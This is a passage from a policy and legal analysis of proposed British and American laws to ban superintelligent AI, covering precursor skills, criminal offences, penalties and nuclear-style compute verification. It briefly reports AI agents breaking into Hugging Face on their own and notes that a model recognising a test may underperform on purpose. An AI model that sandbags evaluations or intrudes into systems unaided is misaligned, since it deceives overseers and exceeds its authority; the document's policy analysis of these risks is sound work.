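A system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill "independently", meaning that any human involvement is nominal, consists of following the system's directions, or otherwise falls short of meaningful control. OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face on their own, would almost certainly meet this test, but a programming assistant whose user decides every step would not.

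The draft treats work designed to produce a "material improvement" in such a skill as facilitating ASI, which would be a crime. An improvement is material if an expert in testing AI would consider it meaningful. Having the skill would not in itself make a model illegal, so a company could keep selling today's model but commit an offence by working to materially improve the skill in the next one.

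This would cover a lot of ordinary work. Security firms use AI agents to break into their clients' networks, with permission, to find weak points before criminals do. An agent that can do this can also break in without permission. The clause on money sets no minimum, so it would cover an agent that earns £30 a month running an online shop, because that is enough to rent a small server, which is infrastructure. A system that designs family cars unaided might also count, because a car is a vehicle that can cause physical harm. A court could exclude it, though, since the clause is about technologies that pose a substantial risk to the public. The manipulation clause is narrower because it requires serious consequences and excludes conduct protected by the right to free expression, so an ordinary sales chatbot should fall outside it.

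General improvements are a bigger worry for developers, since a model that gets better at finding errors in software also gets better at exploiting them. The draft would require the minister's regulations to cover abilities that are harmless in themselves but likely to improve a precursor skill, and programming is an obvious candidate. The minister would also have to show Parliament that the precautions went no further than the risk required, and review that justification at least every six months. Depending on how the minister used this power, the regulations could leave most commercial software work alone or restrict nearly all training of general-purpose models.

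Evaluators can at least test skills directly, for example by counting how many practice networks a model breaks into. Suppose one version succeeds on 40 out of 100 and the next on 48. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so experts might disagree about whether the increase is meaningful. Scores also depend on the tools and time the testers allow, and a model that recognises a test may do worse on purpose. The regulations could set numerical thresholds, but the draft treats them as evidence rather than conclusive proof, so a developer that stayed below all of them could still be convicted.

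The US bill's list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" includes, according to Roll Call, the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call's report doesn't mention a condition like the British one about independence, and without one the list is very broad. The capacity to deceive humans, for example, would cover poker programs that bluff and any chatbot, since chatbots can write convincing lies.

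Accounts differ on how the bill would treat systems with these characteristics. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on such systems. Stan, describing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, calls a system's ability to change its own functions a warning sign. Reason's complaint that the bill would outlaw AI already in use is largely right if the characteristics trigger a ban, but a broad list is much less of a problem if they only trigger closer inspection.

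### Research objectives

The ControlAI draft also forbids some research because of its aim, whether or not it succeeds. Section 6 calls such aims "precursor accelerants" and would require the minister to list one of them, automated AI research and development. This means trying to get AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". The draft's examples include choosing hypotheses, designing and training models, generating training data, building reward mechanisms and designing AI chips.

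The clause targets recursive self-improvement, which could raise capabilities faster than regulators can respond. But the activities on the list are now part of normal engineering. Companies routinely use one model to write training data for another, and Google has used AI to plan the layout of its own AI chips for years. Ganglani points out that even automated hyperparameter search, in which a program tries different training settings and keeps the best, is a weak form of self-improvement.

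The autonomy condition would exclude some of this. A system has material autonomy only if it sets or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. An engineer who fixes the range of settings for a hyperparameter search in advance has arguably specified the method, but a company that tells a team of agents to find a better training method and returns a week later has not specified or approved the method they use.

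The condition also contains a loophole. For precursor skills, human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" doesn't count under the draft, but for automated research the only test is whether a person approved each stage. A company could pay an engineer to click "approve" 200 times a day without reading the proposals. Copying the stricter wording into section 6 would close the loophole. The definition of material autonomy in that section also mistakenly refers to itself instead of the subsection before it.

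Two members of the US House, Democrat George Whitesides and Republican Pat Harrigan, have proposed monitoring automated AI research instead of banning it. Their Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would track how capable frontier systems are becoming at doing AI research on their own, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office. The announcement also notes that a laboratory's most advanced systems are not always the ones the public sees. A vague definition is less of a problem for monitoring than for a criminal ban, because a company that is unsure whether its work counts can report it. Monitoring would not stop the work, though, and if self-improvement turned out to be fast, the reports might arrive too late to be useful.

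### How the four lines compare

| | Certainty for developers | Ease of measurement | Breadth | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall capability | Low unless the law names a human yardstick and a set of tasks | Low, especially for the power to defeat a government | Depends almost entirely on the yardstick | High, because it doesn't depend on the training method |
| Compute | High if the law says which operations count | High with the developer's records | Includes harmless large models and misses efficient dangerous ones | Low, since the same capability may need a tenth of the compute after 15 months |
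| Dangerous skills | Moderate, but "material improvement" is disputable | Moderate, because tests exist but models can underperform | Wide, since general training improves several skills at once | Fairly high if officials can add skills |
| Research objectives | Low for work that people and AI share | Low, because it depends on plans and working practices | Very wide inside AI companies | High against gains in efficiency |

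Drug laws have run into the same trade-off. A list of banned molecules is clear, but chemists can alter a molecule slightly and sell one that isn't on the list. Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 instead covered any substance capable of producing a psychoactive effect, so Parliament had to exempt alcohol, nicotine and caffeine. A compute threshold likewise encourages developers to design around it, while a broad definition of capability needs exemptions for the useful systems it would otherwise forbid.

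A legislature can attach different consequences to different limits. It could use a compute threshold to decide who must apply for a licence, since a developer who applies unnecessarily loses time and money but doesn't go to prison. It could also require an application when a smaller model does well on tests of dangerous skills, which would catch some of the efficient models that the threshold misses. The regulator could then refuse a licence, or order a project to stop, based on those tests. The clearest crimes would then be training without a licence and continuing after a written order to stop.

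## Drafting the criminal offence

A crime of working towards superintelligence is harder to draft than one of training without a licence, because nobody knows for certain where a training run will lead. The law therefore has to specify what the people in charge must have intended, known or ignored, which lawyers call the mental element of the offence.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model that turns out to be able to disable police networks nationwide without human help. A statute forbids developing such a system. The executive who approved the training run says she only wanted a better programming assistant, and the jury believes her.

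| Mental element | What the prosecutor must prove | Result for the executive |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | She wanted to build such a system, or saw that it was virtually certain to result | Not guilty |
| Knowledge | She knew the model had this ability, or would have it | Guilty only if she carried on after tests revealed the ability |
| Recklessness | She knew of a serious risk and took it unreasonably | Depends on the warnings she had and what she did about them |
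| Strict liability | The company trained the model on her orders | Guilty, however careful she was |

Some companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligence, which would make intention easy to prove, but they would presumably stop saying so once it was a crime. Requiring proof that the defendant knew a model was dangerous works well for an offence of keeping or releasing one, because somebody can have tested the model by then. The same requirement works badly for an offence of training one, and it gives managers a reason not to test.

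Judges resist strict liability for serious crimes. In Sweet v Parsley (1969), a teacher had let rooms in a farmhouse to tenants who smoked cannabis there without her knowledge. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quashed her conviction for managing premises used for smoking cannabis, because courts presume that Parliament does not mean to punish blameless people. Strict liability is easier to defend for licensing breaches punished only by a fine.

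Recklessness is the obvious compromise, but its meaning varies. In 2000 two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to some newspapers behind an English shop, expecting them to burn out, and caused about £1 million of damage. The trial court convicted them because a reasonable adult would have seen the danger. The House of Lords overturned the convictions in R v G (2003) and held that people are reckless about damaging property only if they are aware of the risk themselves.

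### The offences in the British draft

ControlAI wrote its bill with the help of the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg and had a full draft by May 2026. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported its publication on 7 September, the day before Sobel was due to introduce it. The wording may have changed slightly in between, since Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the definition of ASI with "capability" where the May draft has "capabilities". The difference could be an edit or a copying error, and it doesn't affect the offences.

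Section 7 of the ControlAI draft makes it a crime to intentionally engage in activities "designed to develop, or facilitate the development of" artificial superintelligence. Work on precursor skills and automated AI research counts as facilitating it, so the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that anyone wanted a superintelligence. Proving that an executive set out to make a model considerably better at hacking is enough.

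The draft also rules out some likely excuses for the intentional offence. Defendants can't avoid liability by showing that they meant to produce benefits, that the work was a sideline to other research, or that they followed a voluntary safety code, such as a company's own published safety framework.

The second offence in section 7 is acting with reckless disregard. Under the two-part test in section 8, there must be a substantial risk of the person developing ASI or helping someone else develop it, and the person must have failed to treat that risk the way a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have.

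This is wider than recklessness in R v G, because a person who never thought about the risk can be guilty. The test compares defendants with people who have the same knowledge, so the boys in that case would probably still go free, but a chief scientist would not. The wider test is justified because otherwise the best defence would be to avoid thinking about the danger. English law already allows a life sentence for gross negligence manslaughter, which doesn't require awareness of the risk either, but that crime requires a death.

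Section 8 makes both parts easier to prove. The court presumes a substantial risk if the defendant's work resulted in, or was "materially connected with", a material improvement in a precursor skill. Nearly every new frontier model is better than the last at finding flaws in software, so this presumption could apply to most major releases. The clause does not expressly allow a defendant to rebut it, but the next subsection, on broken precautions, does allow contrary evidence, so a prosecutor could argue that the omission was deliberate.

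Failing to follow one of the minister's prescribed precautions, such as a rule on filtering training data, is enough to establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. The breach must have happened at the time of the offence and be materially connected with the risk. On its own, such a breach leads only to a fine, but if the prosecutor chose the more serious charge, the same breach could help to put a company's managers in prison for life.

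The court must also consider whether the danger was foreseeable, whether the defendant ignored warnings or test results, and what extra precautions the defendant took. Precautions count only if they were meant to prevent the creation of ASI, so a court deciding whether a company had been reckless would give it no credit for a system designed to contain ASI, even an excellent one.

### Punishing companies and destroying models

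Under section 17, individuals face up to life imprisonment. Companies face a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover in the previous business year, whichever is greater. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 uses the same formula. For each day the offence continues, the court can add up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. For a company with annual sales of £10 billion, the first fine could reach £1 billion and the daily fine about £1.4 million.

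Turnover is a poor measure of an AI start-up, though. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 to build safe superintelligence, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A company like that would face a maximum fine of £18 million. Basing the fine on money raised or spent on compute would solve this problem.

The clause provides for the confiscation and destruction, after a conviction, of the weights and their backups, training data, code, research records and hardware, with no exception for innocent owners. If a convicted company had rented 100,000 H100s, the court might have to destroy more than $2 billion worth of a cloud provider's chips, even though they could safely be used to run weather forecasts. Courts would probably limit this because the European Convention on Human Rights protects property, but the draft should state the limit explicitly.

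The clause may also be too narrow, because it covers only items used in or produced by the development of "an ASI system". After a conviction for recklessness, the defence could argue that no such system ever existed and that the weights belong to an ordinary model. The draft should cover any model involved in the offence.

Some penalties depend on incorrect cross-references. Section 20 sets the fine for an offence under section 13(7), but that subsection only requires the Home Secretary to review an assessment, and the offence of ignoring precautions is in 13(9). Section 18 applies the penalties in section 17, including life imprisonment, to automated AI research under section 14(1), but section 14 has no subsections. British judges can correct an obvious slip in a statute, but in Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution (2000) the Lords warned that courts may hesitate to do so when a law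 imposes punishment.

### Employees and self-reporting

Section 22 extends every offence to individuals who are partly responsible for someone else's crime, or who take part in activities that contribute to it. This could include an electrician who wires the data centre used for the crime. British statutes more often make directors liable for a company's offence only if they consented to it or connived at it.

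To escape liability, an individual must show all three of the following: that they did not intend to take part in activities that might amount to or contribute to an offence, that they could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and that they took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The electrician would easily satisfy the first two. The third is less clear, because it might require asking the customer what the building is for. A junior programmer whose manager lied when she asked about the work would have a much better defence than one who never asked. The drafters may want to encourage such questions, but the risk of a life sentence is a harsh way to do it.

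Section 23 requires the Home Secretary to create a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of prosecution doesn't stop people from disclosing accidents. The scheme would help only those who could show that they had taken prescribed measures to avoid an offence. People who gave useful evidence against others before coming under investigation would also get reduced liability, much as members of price-fixing cartels can under competition law. American aviation has a similar scheme. Since the 1970s, pilots who promptly report an accidental breach of the flying rules have usually avoided a penalty, as long as the breach involved no crime or accident.

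The timing needs correcting, because the act would come into force three months after royal assent, while the Home Secretary would have six months to set up the scheme. For up to three months, a company that discovered an alarming result would be subject to the offence without knowing whether a report would protect it. The scheme's details also matter more than usual, because the report might be the only evidence of the crime.

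### The American penalties and the nuclear comparison

The offence in the Sanders-Casar bill is simpler and in some ways wider. Reason reports that the text introduced in September bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six precursor traits. Internal deployment counts too. Criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The sponsors claimed in their press release that current models can hack into computers and automate AI research, both listed traits, so a developer would find it hard to deny having been warned.

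Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, although Cappelletti says this applies "in some cases". The penalties would also cover attempts to get around the ban or the pause, according to the sponsors' summary. MeriTalk reports that the corporate death penalty would dissolve a company and cancel its charter.

Investors fear dissolution more than a fine, but a court can't undo a dissolution. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had about 28,000 employees in the United States when a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002, and it collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. A dissolved company also normally sells its assets to pay its creditors, and an AI company's most valuable asset may be its weights. Under the summary by Sanders and Casar, the new department would supervise the destruction of superintelligence, but a buyer could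 still acquire an unfinished model unless the statute also covered unfinished models.

The sponsors' comparison with nuclear weapons penalties fits one federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 832, but not 42 U.S.C. 2272, which sets a 25-year minimum sentence for developing an atomic weapon. Section 832 sets a maximum of 20 years for wilfully taking part in a nuclear weapons programme of a terrorist organisation or a state sponsor of terrorism, or knowingly giving such a programme material support.

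The comparison with nuclear crimes is even weaker on the mental element. Those crimes require a defendant to act knowingly or wilfully, while the AI bill would also imprison people for recklessness. This would make it easier to convict someone, though the bill's sentences are lower than those for building a bomb. The British draft is closer to its nuclear counterpart. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, a person can be imprisoned for up to life for developing a nuclear weapon, or for helping someone else to develop one if they know, or have reason to believe, that they are helping.

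### Three invented cases

Assume that the British draft is in force and the minister has listed the precursor skills.

**The executive.** A research director in London approves a training run to improve an agent that breaks into clients' networks, with their permission, and reports the weak points. The run raises the number of practice networks the agent can break into unaided from 40 in 100 to 70. She is probably guilty of the intentional offence, because she wanted a material improvement in a precursor skill and section 7 disregards her useful purpose. She would be guilty even if the run had failed, because the work only has to be "designed to" produce the improvement. Her best defence is that people meaningfully direct the agent's attacks, so it doesn't have the skill "independently". When sentencing her, the court must consider her seniority and any steps she took to limit the risk. Under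 the American bill she could face 20 years in prison, because an ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers is one of the six traits.

**The academic.** A lecturer in Manchester publishes a method that halves the compute needed to train a language model. She did the work herself, so it isn't automated research, and she doesn't want to help anyone build ASI. The intentional offence doesn't fit, but recklessness might. If a company uses her method the following year and its next model is much better at hacking, a prosecutor could argue that her paper was "materially connected with" the improvement and ask the court to presume a substantial risk. She would answer that reasonable researchers publish such papers all the time, and a jury would probably acquit her, but her university's lawyers might advise her not to publish. The American ban, as Reason describes it, applies to systems,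 so a paper alone should fall outside it.

Under section 12, any provider of compute that knows or suspects that someone is using it for an offence must tell the Home Secretary. Suspicion is a low bar. In R v Da Silva (2006), a money-laundering case, the Court of Appeal described it as a possibility that is more than fanciful. For example, a company might rent chips to a customer who claims to be modelling proteins, but whose pattern of use looks much more like training a large language model and who won't explain it. Training a language model is not in itself an offence, so the company would need some sign of forbidden work, such as files full of hacking exercises, before it had to report. A provider that fails to report without a reasonable excuse faces a civil penalty.

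The draft doesn't explain what the provider should do next. If it keeps supplying chips, its managers may be contributing to a crime, and they can no longer claim they couldn't have known. If it cuts the customer off, it may destroy evidence or break a contract with an innocent biologist. British money-laundering law lets a bank in a similar position report a suspicious payment and ask for consent to make it. If the authorities don't refuse within seven working days, the bank can go ahead. An AI law could copy this, though the authorities should expect a lot of reports, since banks and other firms in Britain file more than 800,000 a year.

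### Is the offence too vague?

The American bill defines a precursor trait as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. *Reason* notes that the bill's list of these traits includes the capacity to "greatly accelerate" AI research, and that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement once without defining it. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which would have to define it. The British recklessness test has a similar weakness, since it depends on a substantial risk that work "could" make it easier for somebody to develop a system that does not yet exist.

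Supporters can reply that criminal law often relies on broad standards. In 2004 the Court of Appeal upheld the gross negligence manslaughter convictions of two English doctors, Amit Misra and Rajeev Srivastava, who had failed to recognise and treat the infection that killed their patient. The court rejected their argument that the offence was too uncertain to be compatible with human rights law. But medicine has established standards, and other doctors can tell a jury what a competent one would have done. AI companies have few agreed standards for avoiding superintelligence. The prescribed precautions could provide such standards, but the draft sets no deadline for writing the precautions, and the offence should not take effect until they are written.

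An American court can strike down a vague statute, but a British court can only interpret it narrowly or declare it incompatible with human rights, so Parliament has to be more careful. In either country, a regulator could issue advance rulings that bind prosecutors, so that a company could describe a planned training run and learn whether it was lawful before spending the money.

### Who has to prove what?

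Normally the prosecution must prove every part of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. The British draft shifts some of this burden to the defendant through the presumption of substantial risk and the defence for individuals. An innocent employee who had kept no records of the questions she asked might be unable to clear herself.

Supporters of the draft reasonably answer that a developer knows far more about its own precautions than the police do. British law accepts this argument for workplace safety, where an employer has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The Court of Appeal upheld that rule in Davies v Health and Safety Executive (2002), partly because the offence did not carry imprisonment.

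Courts are stricter about requiring defendants to prove a defence when they could go to prison. In a 2004 case, a man was accused of belonging to Hamas, an offence with a maximum sentence of ten years. The Terrorism Act 2000 required him to prove that he had not taken part in its activities while it was banned. The Lords decided that he only had to point to some evidence of this, and the prosecution then had to disprove it. Judges would very likely read the ControlAI defence in the same way, because the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The drafters could write this rule into section 22.

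American courts would probably strike down a similar presumption. In Sandstrom v. Montana (1979), a judge told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The Supreme Court reversed the murder conviction because the jurors might have thought they had to presume intent. Congress could still allow, but not require, a jury to infer a substantial risk from a jump in hacking ability.

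### Free expression

A training run is conduct, which a state can restrict much as it restricts other dangerous work, but publishing a training method is speech. Two of the best-known American cases on publishing technical knowledge, one about encryption and one about the hydrogen bomb, ended without a final ruling on whether the government could restrict publication.

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. The State Department classed the program as a munition, so he needed an export licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge held that source code, the human-readable form of a program, is speech under the First Amendment. In May 1999 an appeal panel ruled by two votes to one that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint (a restriction imposed before publication), because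 officials had no clear standards to follow and applicants could not get a proper review in court.

Bernstein v. United States has limited value as a precedent. The appeal court withdrew the panel's decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before they did. The panel had also not ruled on object code, the form of a program that machines run. Model weights are closer to object code, since people can't read billions of numbers as an argument. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), another appeal court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the law targeted what the program did. That reasoning could support a ban on releasing dangerous weights.

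*United States v. The Progressive* is more favourable to the government. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would seriously damage free speech, but wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear annihilation.

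Supporters of an AI ban make a similar argument about irreversible harm. But Warren's order was a preliminary injunction, and no appeal court ruled on it. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. The case therefore left open whether the secrecy rule is constitutional and whether the government could have prosecuted Morland after publication. It also showed that an injunction achieves little once other people can work out the same facts.

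Another federal law is a better model for the academic's case. Under 18 U.S.C. 842(p), it is a crime to teach someone to make a bomb if the teacher intends the bomb to be used in a violent federal crime, or knows that the student does. A similar rule for AI would let the Manchester lecturer publish her method, but she could go to prison for explaining it privately to a laboratory that she knew was building a superintelligence.

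## What the nuclear treaties show about limits and inspections

Supporters of a treaty on superintelligence often point to nuclear weapons, which governments have limited by treaty since 1963. The main agreement is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. It has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

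### The bargain between the members

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Article I bars these states from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping a state without them to build one, but they may keep their own.

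Non-nuclear members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promise in Article II never to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In Article III they agree to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The same article bars all members from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially made for processing it, to a non-nuclear state unless the material there is open to inspection.

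In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament but sets no deadline. Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The departing state has to describe those events but doesn't need anyone's consent.

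The disarmament promise has caused lasting resentment. Members review the treaty about every five years, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. Successive drafts had already lost references to the urgency of disarmament and criticism of growing arsenals. The final dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping the sentence and Iran refused to accept it, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the nuclear powers for resisting serious talks on disarmament.

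An AI treaty that let a few countries keep building superintelligence would probably cause the same resentment. The MIRI draft avoids this by banning the United States and China from building it too. It still treats members unequally, because those two countries would be the first members of its governing council.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Under IAEA safeguards, a non-nuclear state first declares its nuclear material and the places where it keeps or processes it. Inspectors then compare the operator's records with what they find. To calculate how much material is missing, they add everything that arrived to the opening stock, then subtract everything that left and the closing stock. For example, a store that begins the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 80 kg should hold 170 kg. If the inspectors find only 161 kg, 9 kg is missing.

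Whether 9 kg matters depends on what the IAEA calls a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a state to make a bomb. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if it had everything else ready.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
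| Highly enriched uranium metal (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times determine how often inspectors have to visit. Under older IAEA guidance, the time allowed for detecting a diversion should roughly match the time needed to use the material. In practice the agency aims to detect the loss of 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium within a month.

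Accounts alone are not enough at large plants that handle powders and liquids. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 0.5 per cent, the uncertainty is 40 kg, or five significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also install cameras and put seals on containers. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it doesn't prevent them from doing so. The agency also has to watch for operators who falsify records, replace real fuel with dummy fuel, or borrow material from another site for the day of the inspection.

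The IAEA set its significant quantity partly with its budget in mind. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, while the IAEA uses 8 kg. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites.

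### Counting chip-hours instead of kilograms

A compute threshold works similarly. The treaty sets an amount of computing that might be dangerous, owners declare their chips, and inspectors check that nobody has diverted enough computing time to reach the limit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this compute accounting. A data centre would log what its chips did, and inspectors would check the log, partly by rerunning some of the declared work. The operator would then show that too little time was left over for a forbidden training run.

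The MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations is the equivalent of a significant quantity. An H100 working at 40 per cent of full speed would take about 700,000 hours to reach it. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so a forbidden run of that size would use just under 1 per cent of them. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the chips' time to rule one out, a problem much like the one at the plutonium plant.

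Inspectors would also have less time. A thousand diverted H100s would finish the run in about 29 days, and 10,000 would finish it in under three days, less than half the shortest conversion time in the IAEA's table. Monthly visits might catch the smaller operation but would probably come too late for the larger one.

Computing differs from plutonium in two other ways. Inspectors who doubt a figure for plutonium can weigh the metal again, but they can't remeasure computing time after it has been used, so they need reliable logs from the period or some way to repeat the work. The IAEA has also been able to use the same 8 kg figure for decades because the physics of plutonium doesn't change. If algorithmic efficiency keeps improving about sixfold a year, in two years a run of about 19,000 chip-hours will produce what takes 700,000 now. That is less than 0.03 per cent of the data centre's monthly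 capacity.

AI training also has no agreed danger point from which to calculate a limit. Bomb designers know roughly how much plutonium a weapon needs, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the paper that contains the MIRI draft, they therefore chose a low limit, which the parties could change later. The NPT would be a poor model for such changes. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member that sits on the IAEA's board, and the parties have never adopted one.

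### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and for years IAEA inspectors found no diversion of the material it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, close to buildings the IAEA regularly visited. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots over inspectors photographing trucks full of enrichment equipment.

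The equipment included calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then largely abandoned as inefficient. Few foreign experts expected anyone to use them again. Inspectors of an AI treaty could make the same mistake if they tracked only the newest chips, because a state willing to use more electricity and time could train a model on many older ones.

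Until then, safeguards had mostly tested whether a state's declaration was correct. Iraq had left things out of its declaration, so the IAEA began a programme in 1993 to check whether declarations were also complete. This led to the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must also declare things such as uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared uranium or plutonium.

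About 140 states have an Additional Protocol in force, which gives international nuclear inspectors broader powers, but adopting one is voluntary. Iran applied its protocol from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016, then stopped in February 2021. An AI treaty would do better to include these kinds of powers from the start, because the states with the most to hide have the least reason to accept them later.

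### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and made its first full declaration to the IAEA in 1992. It said it had separated plutonium once, producing less than 100 grams, but the chemistry of samples taken by inspectors suggested that it had done so several times. In this case, accounting exposed a false declaration about a small amount of plutonium.

When the agency asked to examine two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. It suspended the notice one day before the three-month notice period ended, and later froze its plutonium production under a deal with the United States. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, on the grounds that it had already served all but one day of its notice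 in 1993. It tested its first bomb in October 2006. The other members have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid, and the usual count of 191 parties still includes North Korea.

Because states have the right to leave, a state can build up its skills and equipment as a member and make the weapon afterwards. North Korea took more than three and a half years to test a weapon after leaving. A state with 10,000 H100s that left an AI treaty could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations, ten times the MIRI limit, in about a month. Three months' notice would help the other parties only if they could see the chips and act before the notice ran out.

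### Iran up to late 2026

According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent in June 2025, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. At 60 per cent, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. On 12 June the agency's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors.

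In November 2026 the IAEA still had no access to Iran's bombed sites. Its only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). By then the agency hadn't checked the highly enriched uranium for 17 months, although its goal is to detect a diversion within one month. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the first attack. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that inspectors have never visited the plant and that the agency doesn't know exactly where it is.

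The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming his country would be "reversing cause and effect", according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state media outlet. Iran says it will resume its obligations when conditions allow but can't discuss monitoring while an American president threatens more attacks. It may also leave the NPT. The head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said in November that parliament would quickly pass a law to withdraw once the leadership decided to, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026).

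Some supporters of an AI ban cite the American strike as a precedent for enforcement, for example on the page *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The strike is a discouraging precedent for verification, because although it destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about, the inspectors lost track of the uranium. After an attack on a data centre, inspectors might likewise be unable to tell whether someone had already copied the model's weights elsewhere.

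### How much credit the treaty deserves

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There are now nine: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. Of the states that joined the treaty as non-nuclear members, only North Korea has since built a bomb.

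Few states have nuclear weapons, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty may not be the main reason. States that didn't want nuclear weapons had little to lose by joining, while India, Pakistan and Israel, which wanted them, stayed out. Sweden had largely given up its bomb project before it signed. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and a bomb of their own could have put that protection at risk.

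South Korea was secretly working on a bomb in the early 1970s, and the United States threatened to withdraw support unless it stopped. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and abandoned the project soon afterwards. American pressure probably mattered most, but the treaty gave the United States a clear commitment to demand and a way to check that South Korea was keeping it. An AI treaty would need similar backing from powerful states, and it couldn't rely on many countries having no interest in the technology.

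The book's website also points out that no large-scale nuclear war has happened, although many experts predicted one after 1945. But the NPT did not disarm the countries most able to fight such a war, so fear of retaliation is at least as good an explanation as the treaty.

### Banning a visible act

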